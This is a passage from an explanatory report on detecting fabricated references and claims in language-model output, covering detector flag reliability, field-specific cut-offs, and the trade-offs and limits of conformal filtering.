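The detector is equally good in both cases, but when only 5% of the references are invented, about two flags in three are wrong, and users may start to ignore them. For half the flags to be right while the detector still catches 45 inventions, it could wrongly flag at most 45 of the 950 real references, or 4.7%. When 40% are invented, the flags are reliable, but the detector misses so many inventions that the absence of a flag gives little assurance that a reference is real.

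Whether to check an unflagged reference also depends on the harm it could do. If missing an invented reference is 100 times as bad as spending the time to check one, any reference with more than a 1% chance of being invented is worth checking. If 5% of the references are invented, the 860 unflagged ones each have a 0.6% chance of being invented, so a user can skip them. If 40% are invented, the chance for unflagged references is above 1%, so the user should check all 1,000 and the detector saves no work.

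Current probes would save less checking. On long answers, the best ones catch about 70% of inventions and wrongly flag about 10% of real items. If 5% of 1,000 references were invented, such a probe would leave 870 unflagged, including 15 inventions. Each unflagged reference would then have a 1.7% chance of being invented, so by the same rule the user should check everything.

A detector therefore needs a different cut-off in each field. It should flag only the most suspicious items where fabrication is rare and checking takes a lot of work, and flag more where fabrication is common or very harmful, even if that means more false alarms. A single cut-off for all of science or all of law would still be too crude, because fabrication rates vary within fields. GPT-4o invented references far more often on less-studied disorders than on depression, so the same flag would be more likely to be right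 on the less-studied ones.

### Withholding doubtful claims

Conformal methods choose the cut-off from data so that the final answers meet a stated error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies them to text. A model splits each answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The software removes the claims that score below the cut-off and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

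To set the cut-off, people first check the claims in a sample of answers, say 99. For each answer, they find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. They sort these 99 values from lowest to highest and use the 90th. A new answer from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated, but with poor scores the software removes more true claims.

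The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble those in the sample, and it may fail if they differ drastically. It also holds only on average across all questions. If 80% of the questions are general and 20% are legal, the software could meet a 90% target with 97% of general answers free of false claims but only 62% of legal ones. A law firm would need a sample of legal questions, and probably separate samples for landmark and little-known cases. At the pace of the students who checked *HALLUHARD*'s research answers, labelling 99 answers would take about 100 hours.

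Removing claims can also damage the ones that remain. If the software deletes the sentence that states a legal rule, the sentence applying the rule no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

The better the scores separate true claims from false ones, the less useful content is lost. Obeso and colleagues measured this loss in a simpler system with no guarantee, which stopped mid-answer and declined whenever the probe's risk score passed 0.5. Their results imply that, for every 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but its right answers also fell from about 212 to 96. The system lost more than half of its right answers, and about half of the answers it still gave were wrong.

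Repeated errors can make a conformal guarantee useless. Suppose a filter deletes every claim below a confidence threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of answers contain no false claims. If the confidence score measures how often the model repeats a claim, a false claim that it repeats every time gets the highest possible score, and a threshold high enough to delete that claim deletes all the others too. If 15% of answers contain such a claim, the filter can meet the 90% target only by returning empty answers.
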